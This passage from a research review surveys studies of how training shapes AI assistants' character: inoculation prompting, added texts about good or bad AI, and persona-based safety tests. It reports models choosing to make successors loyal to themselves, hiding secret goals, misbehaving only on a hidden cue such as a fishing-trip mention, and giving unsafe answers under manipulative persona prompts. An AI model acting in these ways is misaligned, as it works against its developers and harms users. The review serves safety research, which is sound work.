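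This result fits poorly with Marks and colleagues' explanation. If the models had learned only that they behave badly when someone asks them to, an instruction *not* to behave that way should have been safe. The models seem to have linked the character partly to the form of the instruction, as the surface-style explanation of persona effects would predict. Results also varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculating instruction worked much better, so Dubiński and colleagues present this experiment as an example of what can happen.

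This problem is smaller when a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, again with an inoculating instruction. With that instruction restored, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. When companies use the method in reinforcement learning, as Anthropic has, the model probably learns from its own answers and written reasoning, so the other figures may overstate the risk there.

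*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the method to midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and uses an invented word in the instructions. After further training on risky advice, the model gave misaligned answers 21% of the time by default and between 38% and 51% of the time when given cues that suggested a special setting but did not contain the invented word. These cues had no effect before the training on risky advice. Here too, the model often responded to the invented word even when the instruction negated it.

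### Adding well-behaved AI to the training text

Inoculation deals with bad examples late in training. Developers can also give the model a better idea of what an AI assistant is like from the start, and Marks and colleagues recommend doing this by adding good AI characters to the training data. Much writing about AI concerns machines that turn on people, and models learn from it. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model completed it with making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Claude's training probably didn't reward that goal.

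In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems in these documents faced high-stakes decisions, and they chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

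The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The invented documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

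| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters most because it covers new situations. The drop there from 40% to 6% shows that the lesson carried over, though these situations had the same two-choice format and the same model had written them. For each scenario in the other column, the model had seen nearly 3,000 documents about similar situations, so it could have learned the answer more or less directly.

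After the same post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The safety examples in the post-training mostly concerned toxicity and dangerous requests, so a company that trained against power-seeking and deception might see a smaller gap. Developers may not need to train a new model from scratch, because adding the documents only in the last 1% or so of training led to bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout.

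The remedy also lowered scores by two to four percentage points on average across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. Some individual losses were larger, such as a fall from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning when the documents were present throughout. The researchers trained each version only once, so part of these differences may be chance.

Filtering helped less and would remove more material. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including stories with evil machines such as HAL 9000. Average test scores fell by only one point, but none of the tests involved writing fiction or understanding a villain. Removing such material may also be counterproductive. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may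 be easier to train out of a model that has already learned a clear concept of it.

A narrower filter that removes only stories whose harmful characters resemble an assistant might spare most fiction. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants absorb traits from the human characters they resemble. The researchers trained models on invented stories in which one type of character had an odd trait, such as talking about bees, and checked whether the assistant picked it up in ordinary conversation. When the stories had helpers who became harmful after someone insulted them, the assistant also became harmful when insulted. If resemblance is what matters, a spiteful secretary in a novel could affect an assistant's behavior more than a murderous pirate would, because the secretary's role is closer to the assistant's.

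Researchers disagree about how well the benefits survive later training. The training in *Alignment Pretraining* did not include the reinforcement learning that large companies now use. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed results from similar methods. In one study the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but in another it tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length. In a third, the effects were weaker when a model had to resist active pressure, as it must under a hostile persona prompt.

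Teaching a model the reasons for its principles and then training it on examples of following them seems to help. Anthropic researchers trained two Qwen models on documents explaining a set of principles, then on conversations that followed them. Misaligned behaviour in tests of AI agents fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other, and neither step alone reduced it nearly as much. Other work at Anthropic found that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the training material. Training on scenarios close to those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate measures, so it may mostly make the test a less reliable guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

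All of this work concerns the assistant's own character, so it doesn't show what happens when a user asks the improved assistant to be somebody else. Tice and colleagues tested whether their documents protected a model against emergent misalignment and found that they didn't. The model's default character was better, but narrow training on bad examples could still bring out a worse one.

### Testing models in character

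Developers can't judge any of these remedies from default behaviour alone. Dubiński and colleagues asked eight standard questions 100 times each. If a model gives no bad answers in 800 attempts, its true rate on those questions is probably below 3/800, or about 0.4%. The test doesn't measure its rate in other contexts. Suppose 2% of real conversations contain a cue that raises the rate to 25%. The model would then misbehave in 5,000 conversations per million while passing the standard test.

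The cues can be ordinary. In another of their experiments, a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples were recipes for fish with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Someone who didn't know about the recipes would have little reason to try that question.

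Testers can at least try the kinds of persona that people are likely to use. In *Persona Non Grata* (a different paper from Guerra-Solano and Li's), Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 25 personalities, from agreeable to manipulative, and about 380 harmful requests on subjects such as medicine, privacy and violence. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe. In some tests, the prompt also included five harmless conversations in which the character spoke.

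| Model | Unsafe answers with a described persona | With harmless conversations added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% |

Without a persona, Llama gave unsafe answers 3.3% of the time. The average rates of unsafe answers depend on which personalities the researchers chose, and a typical product would probably use milder ones. The most dangerous personas were largely the same across models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96, so a list of risky personas from one model should be useful for testing another. Adding harmless conversations is easy and worked very well in Gemma, but it hardly worked in the Qwen models. Two reasoning models also gave unsafe answers 15% to 18% of the time. Different ways of inducing a persona can expose different weaknesses, so passing a test with persona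 prompts doesn't show that a model is safe in every character.

A model that refused to play any character would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. Developers therefore also need to measure what a remedy takes away, by asking the same personas for things they should be able to provide, such as a convincing villain for a thriller or a religious traditionalist's case against same-sex marriage that doesn't demean gay people.
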